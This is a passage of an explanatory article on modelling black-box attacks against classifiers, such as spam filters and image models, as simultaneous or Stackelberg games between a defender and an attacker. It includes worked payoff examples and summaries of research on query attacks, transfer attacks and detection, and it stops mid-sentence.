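# Black-Box Attacks on Classifiers as Simultaneous Games between Defender and Attacker

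## What is a simultaneous defend-attack game?

A simultaneous defend-attack game is a mathematical model of a conflict in which one party protects a system, another tries to defeat it, and each chooses an action without seeing the other's choice. Machine learning researchers use such games to study attacks on classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, usually by a rule fitted to many labelled examples. An email filter, for example, sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and is trained on old messages that people have already labelled. Banks use classifiers to flag fraudulent payments, and antivirus companies use them to recognise malicious programs.

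In each of these settings, someone who can change the data profits when the classifier errs. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) describes how early spam filters worked quite well until spammers learned to insert innocent words into their messages and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers adapted the filters to catch these tricks, and the spammers moved on to new ones.

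Standard machine learning theory does not account for an attacker. It assumes that training examples and later inputs come from the same statistical source, so a rule that works on the first will work on the second. Some methods allow the source to change over time, but they assume that the change does not depend on the classifier. A spammer, however, changes messages in response to the filter. Predicting how well a filter will perform therefore requires a model that includes both the choice of filter and the choice of message. Game theory provides such models.

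### Two players and two places to attack

The two players are the defender, who trains and runs the classifier, and the attacker, who alters data to make it misclassify. Some papers call the defender the learner, and the attacker the adversary or the data generator. For a spam filter, the defender's choices include the training set, the message features to measure, the learning algorithm and the score above which a message counts as spam. The attacker chooses which data to alter and how.

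The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks that happen while a machine learning model is being trained from those that happen once it is in use. In an evasion attack, the model is already in use, and the attacker changes an input to fool it, as when a spammer rewrites a message so that a spam filter labels it legitimate. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, which makes the resulting classifier worse. A spammer who controls many email accounts could do this by reporting newsletters as spam or marking spam as wanted mail, if the company that runs the filter uses such reports the next time it trains. Some attackers use poisoning to make the classifier useless for everybody, while others want it to fail only on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds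 the same pattern to the inputs that the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong.

Evasion has received more attention than attacks on training data. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (2019), attribute this partly to the special privileges an attacker often needs to access the training data and its labels, while an evasion attempt can be as simple as sending an email.

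### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks*, a 2024 study of attacks on the software that detects intrusions into car networks, uses the usual three categories. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. For example, a white-box spammer would have a copy of the filter and could calculate the score of any draft before sending it. A grey-box spammer might know which collection of old messages the defender trained on but not have the filter, and a black-box spammer would have neither the filter nor that knowledge.

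According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on altered inputs, the literature uses "black box" inconsistently, and many papers that use the term allow the attacker varying amounts of grey-box access. One source of confusion is whether a black-box attacker may send trial inputs to the classifier and see its answers. How well black-box attacks fit the model of a simultaneous game largely depends on whether this is allowed.

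### Links or wording: a small game

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the options each player has, and a payoff to each player for every combination of options. A small made-up example is enough to introduce the ideas that the larger models use.

Suppose that a filter has time to run only one of two checks on each message. It can examine the links or it can examine the wording. The spammer can disguise the links, for example by routing them through a newly registered address, or can disguise the wording by misspelling the telltale words, but has no time for both. A strategy is a rule for choosing among one's options, and a pure strategy is the simplest such rule, a single fixed choice. Each player here has two pure strategies. Let the spammer's payoff be the chance that the message reaches the inbox, with these invented values:

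| | Spammer disguises links | Spammer disguises wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter checks links** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Filter checks wording** | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Let the defender's payoff be the negative of the attacker's. The two payoffs then add up to zero in every cell, so the game is zero-sum, and whatever one player gains the other loses. This assumption is a considerable simplification, because the interests of real spammers and defenders are not completely opposed. Spammers also care about what they give up by using a disguise, and defenders care about legitimate mail blocked by mistake.

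A player's best response is the choice that serves that player best, given what the other player does. If the filter checks links, the spammer's best response is to disguise the links, which gives the spam a 0.8 chance of getting through instead of 0.2. If the filter checks wording, the spammer's best response is to disguise the wording, for a chance of 0.6 instead of 0.3. The defender wants to lower that chance, so its best response to disguised links is to check the wording (0.3 instead of 0.8), and its best response to disguised wording is to check the links (0.2 instead of 0.6).

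A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing only their own. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies because in each of the table's four cells, one player would gain by switching. If the filter checks links and the spammer disguises links, the defender would rather check wording. Once the filter checks wording, the spammer would rather disguise wording. The defender would then rather check links, and the spammer would go back to disguising links.

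It does have one in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies: the player draws the choice at random, with chances fixed beforehand. (John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium when the players may mix.) Let the defender check links with probability p and wording with probability 1 − p. A message with disguised links then gets through with probability

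0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p,

and a message with disguised wording gets through with probability

0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p.

If one of these were larger, the spammer would always use the corresponding disguise, and the defender would want to change the odds. At p = 1/2, for instance, disguised links succeed 55% of the time and disguised wording 40%, so the spammer would always disguise links and the defender would regret having checked links so often. The defender avoids this regret only when the two expressions are equal. Setting 0.3 + 0.5p = 0.6 − 0.4p gives p = 1/3.

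Similarly, let q be the probability that the spammer disguises links. If the filter checks links, the message gets through with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. If it checks wording, the message gets through with probability 0.3q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.3q. These probabilities are equal when q = 4/9.

In equilibrium, the defender checks links one third of the time, the spammer disguises links four ninths of the time, and the share of spam that gets through is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 7/15, or about 0.467. Counting messages gives the same figure. Out of every 27 messages, on average, the defender checks links in 4 with disguised links and 5 with disguised wording, and checks wording in 8 with disguised links and 10 with disguised wording. Weighting these counts by the chances in the table gives 12.6 out of 27, or 7/15.

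The defender favors checking the wording because the worst outcome in the table, 0.8, occurs when the defender checks links and the spammer has disguised them. The two checks are useful against different messages, and if the filter dropped one entirely, the spammer could always use the disguise that beats the remaining check.

### Why the clock does not matter

This calculation requires only that neither player has seen the other's choice when making their own, which is how Zhou and colleagues define a simultaneous game. The players don't have to choose at the same time. Two firms that submit sealed bids for a contract on different days are in a simultaneous game, because the later bidder doesn't know what the earlier bid was. Similarly, a spam filter is nearly always running before the messages it judges are written, but the game is still simultaneous if the spammer writes the message without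 knowing which check the filter will apply.

The numbers in the table show how much each side gains by seeing the other's choice first, with the options and payoffs unchanged. If the spammer learns which check the filter will run before picking a disguise, a link check lets through 0.8 of the spam and a wording check 0.6, so the defender does best to check the wording every time, and 0.6 gets through. If the defender sees the disguise before choosing a check, the spammer can expect to get 0.3 of the spam through by disguising the links and 0.2 by disguising the wording, so it disguises the links. When neither sees the other's choice, the result is 7/15, which is between 0.3 and 0.6.

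In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, observes the commitment and responds. Some of the models that Zhou and colleagues review make the defender the leader, with an attacker who studies the finished classifier. Others make the attacker the leader, with a defender who observes the attacks and then improves the classifier. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defence is easy if the attacker goes first, because the defender can train on the attacks or design preprocessing that removes them. Defence is harder if the defender goes first, because it has to cope with attack methods that appear only afterwards. Many papers never mention the order of moves but implicitly assume that the defender goes first, because they study white-box attackers, who can have full knowledge of a model only if it already exists.

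Spam filtering may or may not be a simultaneous game, depending on what the spammer knows about the filter. Zhou and colleagues describe spammers who send a small set of carefully written messages to learn roughly where the filter's boundary lies, then send their spam in bulk. These spammers have observed something of the defender's choice, and Zhou and colleagues discuss them under games in which the defender leads. A spammer who sends everything at once, without trial messages or any other source of information about the filter, fits the simultaneous game much better.

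Players in a simultaneous game can know a lot about each other, even though neither sees the other's choice before making their own. The spammer in the example does not see which check a given message will meet, but knows that there are two checks and knows all four numbers in the table. From these, the spammer can work out that the filter checks links one time in three. Calculating an equilibrium in this way assumes common knowledge, meaning that both players know each other's options and payoffs, each knows that the other knows, and so on. A black-box attacker described as knowing "nothing about the model" may well lack this knowledge too, and the defender may have only a vague idea of what the attacker wants.

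### The general template

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, observe that most work on protecting classifiers treats the conflict as a game in which each side knows the other's interests and judgements of uncertainty. They consider this assumption unrealistic in security and favour a Bayesian approach, in which the defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker will do. The same four researchers use a general template for simultaneous defend-attack games that allows far more than two checks and two disguises.

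In the template, the defender chooses a decision d from a set 𝒟, and the attacker chooses an attack a from a set 𝒜. The decision may be an entire classifier, including its training data and algorithm. The attack may be a way of rewriting every message the spammer sends. Both choices influence an outcome θ, which is uncertain even when both are known. Each player has a probability distribution for the outcome, p_D(θ | d, a) for the defender and p_A(θ | d, a) for the attacker, and a utility function that measures how good the outcome is for that player, u_D(d, θ) and u_A(a, θ). The utility also depends on the player's own choice because a defence or an attack may use resources whatever the outcome.

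Averaging utility over the possible outcomes gives the expected utility of each pair of choices:

ψ_D(d, a) = ∫ u_D(d, θ) p_D(θ | d, a) dθ

ψ_A(d, a) = ∫ u_A(a, θ) p_A(θ | d, a) dθ

In the links-or-wording game, θ has only two values, "delivered" and "blocked", so a sum of two terms replaces the integral. The spammer gets a utility of 1 for delivery and 0 for a blocked message. If the filter checks links and the spammer has disguised them, ψ_A is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is the entry in the table, and ψ_D is −0.8.

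A pair of choices (d*, a*) is a Nash equilibrium if it satisfies two inequalities:

ψ_D(d*, a*) ≥ ψ_D(d, a*) for every d in 𝒟

ψ_A(d*, a*) ≥ ψ_A(d*, a) for every a in 𝒜

The first inequality fixes the attack at a* and compares d* with every other defence. The second fixes the defence at d* and compares a* with every other attack. Neither compares the equilibrium with a pair in which both the defence and the attack differ, so an equilibrium need not be the best available result for either player. For mixed strategies, d* and a* stand for probability distributions, and ψ_D and ψ_A are averaged over the random draws.

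The template allows the two players to disagree about the odds. Suppose the defender believes that disguised links get past a link check 70% of the time, while the spammer believes they do 80% of the time. If their utilities are exact opposites, ψ_D is −0.7 and ψ_A is 0.8, so the expected utilities do not add up to zero. A conflict over a single message can therefore fail to be zero-sum just because the players have different information about how well the filter works. If there is no uncertainty about θ and each player minimises a cost function, the template becomes the Nash prediction games that researchers have used to train spam filters.

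The game can also be drawn as a bi-agent influence diagram. Square nodes are decisions, round nodes are uncertain quantities and hexagonal nodes are utilities, with different shading for the two players. An arrow into a decision means that the player knows the value at the arrow's start when deciding. An arrow into an outcome or a utility means that the value at the arrow's start influences it. In the simultaneous game, arrows run from both decisions to the outcome θ, and from θ to both utilities. The diagram has no time axis, and the game is simultaneous because no arrow connects the two decisions, which means that neither player knows the other's choice when deciding.

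For white-box attacks, the four researchers add an arrow from the defender's decision to the attacker's, which makes the game sequential. The attacker sees the defence d and chooses the best response a*(d), the attack that maximises ψ_A(d, a). The defender foresees this response and chooses the d that maximises ψ_D(d, a*(d)). The attacker does not need to know the defender's utilities, because the attacker can see the defence, but the defender still needs to know the attacker's. For grey-box attacks, they keep the arrow and add a quantity v that the defender knows and the attacker does not. The attacker sees d, forms beliefs p_A(v | d) about v, and maximises expected utility under those beliefs. Their example is an attacker who knows the data used to train a classifier but has no access to the algorithm. They model black-box attacks as simultaneous games, and their example is an attacker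 who has no information about the classifier and sends altered inputs to try to outguess it.

Matching attacks to templates in this way is a modelling decision, because "black-box" describes how much the attacker knows about the model, while "simultaneous" describes what each player has observed of the other's choice. The attacker in the example has no information, so both terms apply. If an attacker cannot look inside the model but can still learn something about the defender's choice from the model's behaviour, the attack is black-box but the game is not simultaneous.

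### The game view in 2004

Much of this way of thinking goes back to Dalvi and colleagues, who were aware of no earlier systematic treatment of adversaries that adapt to a classifier. They described spam filtering as a game between two players named Classifier and Adversary. Classifier earns a utility for each correct decision, loses utility for each wrong one, and pays a cost for every feature of a message that it measures. Adversary can alter only malicious messages, gains when one of them passes as innocent, and pays for every feature changed. As formulas, with P(x, y) the probability of a message x whose true class is y, A(x) the message after alteration and C the classifier, the two players maximise

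U_C = Σ P(x, y) [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − measurement costs]

U_A = Σ P(x, y) [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

where W is the cost of turning one message into another. Because each side has private costs, the game is not zero-sum. It also contains a natural limit on attacks, since a spammer will not alter a message to the point where it no longer helps to sell the product.

Dalvi and colleagues defined the Nash equilibrium of this game and proved that it exists in a special case, where each possible alteration of a message either has a unit cost or is impossible. They then gave up on computing equilibria in general, partly because there are so many possible classifiers. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a classifier may label each of them either way, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ classifiers, or more than four billion with only five features. The best algorithms they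 knew for games that are not zero-sum could take time exponential in the number of options, which makes the total triply exponential in the number of features. Equilibrium strategies are also based on the assumption that the opponent plays optimally, which they thought highly unrealistic for spam.

Dalvi and colleagues replaced it with a short sequence of best responses. The defender first trains a filter as though no spammer existed. They used naive Bayes, which scores each feature of a message by how strongly it points to spam, adds up the scores and compares the sum with a threshold. The spammer then looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a message down to the threshold. Suppose a message is 3 points over. Removing one word takes off 2 points at a cost of 1, adding an innocent phrase takes off 1 point at a cost of 1, and hiding the link takes off 3 points at a cost of 4.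 The spammer's best plan is to make the first two changes, at a total cost of 2, provided that getting through is worth more than 2. Otherwise the spammer sends the message unchanged. Finally, the defender works out the best filter against a spammer who behaves this way. In experiments on spam, the filter that took the adversary into account could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way.

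The defender's gain depends on where the sequence of moves stops. Suppose the defender in the links-or-wording game starts by checking links, the spammer responds by disguising them, and the defender then switches to checking the wording. At that point 0.3 of the spam gets through, well below the 7/15 at equilibrium. But the spammer's best reply is then to disguise the wording, which raises the fraction getting through to 0.6. Dalvi and colleagues focused on a single move by each player and only briefly discussed what happens when the moves continue.

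Zhou and colleagues list this work by Dalvi and colleagues among the simultaneous games. The label fits the paper's initial definition of equilibrium better than the procedure it uses, because the spammer is a white-box attacker who knows everything about the original filter, including the features it measures and the probabilities it has learned. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied an attacker who must reverse-engineer the classifier.

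## Which black-box attackers really choose without seeing the classifier?

The attacker in Lowd and Meek's paper has no copy of the classifier but can send it inputs and see the labels it returns. Researchers disagree about which game such an attacker plays. Rios Insua and colleagues model black-box attacks as simultaneous games, although earlier in the same article they define a black-box attacker as one who can query the system but knows nothing about its data, features or algorithm. They also remark, about sequential games, that an attacker who moves second has time to observe the system's behaviour and learn from it, and sending queries fits that description.

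*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reserves "black-box" for attackers who query the model and puts transfer attackers, who prepare their inputs on a surrogate (a substitute model), in a separate class. White-box and query attackers can both react to what the defender has done, so both play Stackelberg games with the defender as leader. Only transfer attackers, who have no access to the target, play a simultaneous game.

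Some of this disagreement is about words, since an attacker with no information about the classifier plays a simultaneous game under either account. The substantive disagreement is about query attacks, where Fenaux and colleagues have the better argument.

### A test for simultaneity

The influence diagram of a query attack needs no direct arrow from the defender's decision to the attacker's, because the attacker never sees the classifier itself. But a path still connects the two decisions through the answers to the queries, which the defender's choice influences and the attacker knows when choosing the attack. For any attacker, we should therefore ask whether the attack can depend on anything the defender's choice has caused.

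Let z be everything the attacker observes before choosing an attack, and let p(z | d) be the probability of observing z when the defender chooses d. If p(z | d) is the same for every d, the attacker has learned nothing about the defender's choice and the game is simultaneous. If z reveals d completely, the game is a Stackelberg game. In between, the attacker can use z to revise beliefs about d, but not to identify d with certainty.

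| Attacker | What the attacker observes of the defender's choice | Game |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nothing | Simultaneous |
| Surrogate, no queries | Nothing, if the surrogate comes from independent sources | Simultaneous |
| Limited queries | A few answers | Sequential, partly observed |
| Unlimited queries | The classifier's behaviour on any input | Close to Stackelberg |

### Attackers who send no queries

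A spammer who sends one campaign without trial messages plays a simultaneous game, unless the defender publishes details of the filter. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) describes the Stackelberg model as usually too pessimistic, because email providers and credit card companies do not fully disclose their security measures. If the spammer learns from clicks on the links how many messages got past the filter, and uses this to plan the next campaign, the game becomes sequential.

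*Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes a transfer attacker who has full access to one or more surrogate models, including their parameters, but sends no queries to the target while preparing the attack. The attack works if an input that fools the surrogate also fools the target. This often happens because the two models resemble each other, for instance because their owners trained them on the same public data. Since the resemblance comes from a common cause, the attacker does not need to observe anything the defender did, and the game can still be simultaneous.

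The training data can complicate this. Fenaux and colleagues assume that a transfer attacker has access to the target's training data, or at least to similar public data. This attacker is close to the grey-box attacker of Rios Insua and colleagues, whose game is sequential. Both models can be right, depending on what the defender is choosing. If everyone in the field uses the same public collection of images and the defender decides only how to train on it, knowing the collection reveals nothing about that decision. But if the defender chose the collection from several alternatives, an attacker who knows which one the defender chose knows part of the defender's move.

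An attacker who builds a surrogate by copying the target's answers to thousands of inputs has already observed the target, even if the attack itself then needs no queries. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing group of attacks that start from information learned on surrogates and then adjust it using the target's answers. These count as query attacks in the game, although the surrogate may reduce how many queries they need.

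### Grading what an attacker knows

The categories white-box, grey-box and black-box are too coarse to describe such cases. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, divides an attacker's knowledge more finely, into information about the model, the data, the training process and the defences. It treats each piece of knowledge as the output of an "oracle", an imaginary device that takes an input and returns information. One oracle dominates another if anyone with the first one's output can efficiently compute the second's. For example, access to a model's scores (the probability it gives to each class) dominates access to its labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. The model's parameters dominate both, since anyone who has them can run the model. If neither of two oracles dominates the other, an attacker with both has their combined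 output. Attackers therefore form a branching order instead of a single line from black to white.

Oracles that answer queries also include a count of the queries left. This count distinguishes an attacker with ten queries from one with ten million, though the usual labels put both in the same category.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum find that information about the model has a disproportionate effect on how well attacks work, but that transfer attackers who lack it can do almost as well if they have information about the training data or process. How much an attacker knows is therefore separate from whether the attacker reacts to the defender. A well-informed transfer attacker may be more dangerous than an attacker who can make a few queries, but only the attacker who makes queries has seen anything of the defender's choice.

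### How much is a query worth?

We can use the links-or-wording game to calculate the value of a single query. Suppose the filter picks one of its two checks at random in the morning and keeps it all day. The spammer sends one trial message with disguised links, sees whether it arrives, and then chooses a disguise for the real message.

If the filter checks links with probability 1/3, as in the simultaneous equilibrium, the trial arrives with probability 7/15. When it does arrive, the probability that the filter is checking links rises from 1/3 to 4/7, and the spammer does best to disguise the links again. When the filter blocks it, the probability of a wording check rises from 2/3 to 7/8, and the spammer does best to disguise the wording. The real message then gets through with probability

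7/15 × (0.8 × 4/7 + 0.3 × 3/7) + 8/15 × (0.2 × 1/8 + 0.6 × 7/8) = 8.5/15,

or about 0.567, compared with 0.467 without the trial.

A defender who expects the trial can limit the damage by checking links less often. If p is the probability of a link check, a spammer who follows the result of the trial succeeds with probability 0.51 + 0.17p, and one who ignores it and always disguises the wording succeeds with probability 0.6 − 0.4p. The defender does best when these are equal, at p = 3/19, where the spammer's probability of success is about 0.537. With more trials, this probability rises towards 0.6, its value when the spammer sees the check in advance. In this small game, a single yes-or-no answer moves this probability slightly more than half of the way from the simultaneous result to the Stackelberg one.

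Calling every query attack a Stackelberg game therefore exaggerates what the attacker knows, although queries do reveal something about the classifier. A defender using the Stackelberg solution would always check the wording and let through 60% of the spam. Against a spammer with one trial, the defender does better by checking links three times in nineteen.

The trial is useful only because the filter keeps the same check. If the filter drew a new check for every message, the spammer would learn nothing from the trial about the next draw, and a spammer who already knew the odds could get no more than 7/15 of the spam through, however many trials they sent. In practice, the classifier usually stays the same between the query and the attack. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) note in *The Adaptive Arms Race* that freezing a model once it has passed its tests is good practice, so that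 retraining doesn't introduce new faults, and that this gives attackers time to explore it.

An attacker with unlimited queries can learn the label of any input. The model's parameters stay hidden, but an attack's success depends only on the labels, so the Stackelberg game is a good approximation. Experiments by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues show how quickly an attacker can approach this point. They ran an existing query attack that uses only labels on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the image by less than a fixed distance. Against an ordinary classifier with no further defence, the attack needed an average change of 3.42 after 1,000 queries and 0.41 after 5,000, by which time it had succeeded in all 100 test cases. It also succeeded in all 100 against a classifier trained on altered images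 to make it more robust.

### When the defender reacts too

So far the classifier has stayed fixed while the attacker learned about it, but many defenders retrain. Brückner and colleagues suggest that if the defender can add past attacks to the training data and update the classifier, the situation is better modelled as a simultaneous game played repeatedly. For example, the defender might fit a new filter each week to the previous week's spam while the spammers prepare a new campaign. Each side has seen all the earlier rounds but not the other's current move.

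This works well if each new filter differs enough from the last. If retraining changes only a few weights, a spammer who studied last week's filter knows most of this week's, and the new round is only formally simultaneous. A weekly update also does little against someone who can send thousands of queries in an afternoon.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues developed Adversarial Markov Games for contests that take place within a single afternoon. These are zero-sum games in which the two sides take turns and each sees only part of the situation. The attacker sends a query. The defender sees its content, but not who sent it or why, and returns either the classifier's true label or, to mislead, the second most likely one. The next query is equally likely to come from the attacker or an ordinary user, so a defender who misleads too readily gives ordinary users wrong answers. The attacker does not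 know whether such a defence exists. Each attack can include up to 5,000 queries, and either side can use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward.

Adaptation made a large difference to both sides. On CIFAR-10, two existing attacks succeeded in 0% and 7% of cases against an ordinary classifier protected by a defence with fixed settings. When the attacks could adjust to the defence, they succeeded in 93% and 85% of cases. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then let the defence learn too. In tests on CIFAR-10 and a collection of handwritten digits, with both sides learning at once, the attacks succeeded in between 1% and 36% of cases, even in the runs that went worst for the defender. Success rates eventually levelled off as the sides took turns adapting, which the researchers interpret as a sign of equilibrium. This does not prove equilibrium,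 because it shows only that these learning methods found no further improvement, and the theory does not guarantee that two programs learning at once will settle down.

*On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, a shorter workshop paper by Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, explains the failure of fixed defences by arguing that in a zero-sum game an opponent can exploit any player who follows a fixed strategy. This is too strong as a general statement, because an opponent can exploit a fixed strategy only if it is not an equilibrium strategy. The filter that draws a new check for each message, with a probability of 1/3 for links, follows a fixed rule, and no spammer can get more than 7/15 of the spam past it. Defences whose settings engineers chose by hand will usually not be equilibrium strategies, and the experiments support the paper's argument for these defences.

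### Can a defender take the queries away?

Fenaux and colleagues consider query attacks a lesser threat than transfer attacks because a defender can largely counter them by limiting the rate of queries. If that is right, the defender can partly choose which game to play, since attackers who cannot query have to use surrogates. A stricter alternative is to look for attacks among the queries and ban the accounts that send them.

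Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested a detector of this type. It groups similar queries, then examines the classifier's scores for each group in order of arrival. Similarity alone would produce many false alarms, because successive frames from a security camera are also alike. The scores for ordinary images should vary without a pattern, but an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which makes successive scores correlated. The detector therefore tests for the same dependence on the defender's answers that makes a query attack sequential.

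It recognised nearly all the queries from five existing attacks, after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The false-positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and averaged 0.06 on ImageNet, reaching 0.09 for one attack. Lee and colleagues also tested it against two attacks adapted to avoid detection. Neither succeeded within 50,000 queries, although without any defence they needed only about 20,000 to 35,000. Against Blacklight, an older detector, the adapted attacks succeeded on ImageNet in 35% and 55% of cases.

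These results are encouraging, but they cover only one method of adaptation, with 20 images from each collection, and such figures depend heavily on the set-up. Lee and colleagues found that the adaptive method never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, who defined success differently, found that one of the same attacks beat Blacklight half the time using the same method, and that their own adaptive attacks beat it 78% to 98% of the time. Nobody has yet reported how the 2026 detector performs against attackers who learn this way.

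Even if the detector never made a mistake, the game would not be fully simultaneous, because the detector needs at least 15 similar queries before it can judge a group, and the attacker sees the answers to those. Forty-five answers are very few for an attack that normally needs 20,000, so a simultaneous game is a reasonable approximation in that case if the attacker cannot start again from a new account. The answers matter more to an attacker who already has a good surrogate and only needs to choose between a few prepared attacks, like the spammer with two disguises.

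A defender who misjudges which attacker to expect may train the wrong classifier. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts a model. Lowering it improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. They attribute this to higher rates producing smoother models, whose output changes more gradually as the input changes. A query attacker has to alter an input more to fool a smooth model, but surrogates are typically smooth too, so attacks prepared on them transfer more easily to a smooth model. However, by tuning several training settings together, they found combinations that improved robustness to both kinds of attack, with the best results for systems that spread training and use across several machines.

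## What does a Nash equilibrium of the game guarantee?

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This condition by itself doesn't limit the damage if the attacker departs from the equilibrium. But in zero-sum games, the defender's equilibrium strategy does limit the damage, which is a large part of its appeal in security.

### A cap on the loss

Suppose the filter in the links-or-wording game uses its equilibrium odds, checking links with probability 1/3, independently for each message. Both disguises then succeed 7/15 of the time, so a spammer who always uses the same one does as well as one who tosses a coin or knows the filter's odds. The defender does not have to assume that the spammer is clever or even wants the mail to arrive.

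Any other odds would raise this cap. If the filter checks links more than one time in three, disguised links succeed more than 7/15 of the time, and if it checks them less often, disguised wording does. The spammer can likewise guarantee getting 7/15 of the spam through, whatever the filter does, by disguising links four ninths of the time.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees coincide in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. Let L(x, y) be the average share of spam that gets through when the defender uses the mixed strategy x and the attacker uses y. Then

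min_x max_y L(x, y) = max_y min_x L(x, y).

On the left, the defender chooses the odds whose worst case is least bad for the defender. On the right, the attacker chooses the odds whose worst case is least bad for the attacker. Both sides equal the value of the game, here 7/15. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, notes that a pair of strategies in such a game is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each strategy achieves its own player's guarantee. Some zero-sum games with infinitely many options have no value, so a defender who picks a classifier's weights from a continuous range can rely on the cap only under further conditions.

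The players don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play. Suppose the filter gains a third check, on the sender's address, which lets through 7/15 of the spam under either disguise. The defender now has several equilibrium strategies, such as always using the new check or mixing the two old ones as before. Each forms an equilibrium with the spammer's strategy of disguising links four ninths of the time, and 7/15 of the spam gets through in every case. Equilibria with this property are called interchangeable.

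Knowing the odds does not help the spammer, so the defender can announce them and 0.467 of the spam still gets through. But if the defender draws one check each morning with the same odds and publishes the result, the spammer picks the right disguise every day. Then 0.8 of the spam gets through on link days and 0.6 on wording days, for an average of 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.667. The defender would do better to announce a permanent wording check, which lets through 0.6. In this game, the defender can therefore publish the filter's entire code without loss, as long as the random draws stay secret.

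The cap is an average, so it may not be enough for a bank that cannot afford a single large fraud. It also covers only the attacks in the table, so a spammer who invents a disguise that beats both checks can exceed it. The equilibrium strategy also does not take advantage of a weak opponent. Against a spammer who always disguises links, it still lets through 7/15 of the spam, although a defender willing to give up the cap could do better by always checking the wording.

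### When interests are not exactly opposed

Suppose a mail provider can either send doubtful messages to human reviewers or leave them to an automatic filter, and a spammer can run a heavy or a light campaign. In this invented table, the defender's payoff comes first:

| | Heavy campaign | Light campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **Human reviewers** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Automatic filter** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

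A heavy campaign swamps the reviewers, which delays legitimate mail and leaves the spam undelivered, so both players get nothing. The game has two equilibria in pure strategies. The defender prefers the one with reviewers and a light campaign, and the spammer prefers the one with the automatic filter and a heavy campaign. If each player follows the equilibrium they prefer, the reviewers face a heavy campaign and both players get the worst result in the table. A defender who only wanted to limit the loss would choose the automatic filter, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1.

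A game with only one equilibrium can have a similar problem. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) analysed games in which a defender guards some targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. One of their examples has three targets and one guard. The defender earns 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and nothing for a miss. The attacker earns 1 at an unguarded target and nothing at a guarded one.

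In equilibrium, the defender guards each target with probability 1/3, because otherwise the attacker would strike the least guarded one. The attacker strikes the three targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and the defender earns 6/11 on average. But the attacker is indifferent between the targets, so it has no particular reason to use those probabilities. If the attacker always strikes the first target, the defender's average falls to 1/3.

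A more cautious defender could guard the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Its average payoff is then 6/11 wherever the attacker strikes, since 6/11 × 1 = 3/11 × 2 = 2/11 × 3. This is the defender's maximin strategy, which has the highest worst-case average payoff. It gives the defender as much as the equilibrium does, without relying on the attacker to play its equilibrium strategy. The defender can also calculate it from its own payoffs alone, while the defender's equilibrium strategy depends on the attacker's payoffs.

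### Being watched can help

In the links-or-wording game, the defender could only lose by letting the spammer see more. The next game is different. Conitzer and Korzhyk and colleagues both use these payoffs, to which the labels here add a story about spam:

| | Aggressive campaign | Mild campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **Lax filter** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Strict filter** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A strict filter lowers the defender's payoff by 1 whichever campaign the spammer runs, because the harm from blocking legitimate mail outweighs the benefit of blocking spam. An aggressive campaign leaves the defender's payoff 2 lower than a mild one does. The spammer does well with an aggressive campaign against a lax filter, but benefits from a mild campaign only when a strict filter keeps more aggressive competitors out of the inbox.

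If neither player sees the other's choice, the defender prefers the lax filter, which is better by 1 in both columns. The spammer can work this out and chooses the aggressive campaign. These two choices form the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1.

Now let the defender commit visibly to the strict filter. The spammer responds with a mild campaign, which pays 1 instead of 0, and the defender gets 2. Committing to a mixture is better still. If the filter is strict with probability s and the spammer knows s but not the draw, an aggressive campaign pays the spammer 1 − s and a mild one pays s. The spammer therefore prefers the mild campaign when s is above 1/2, and the defender then gets

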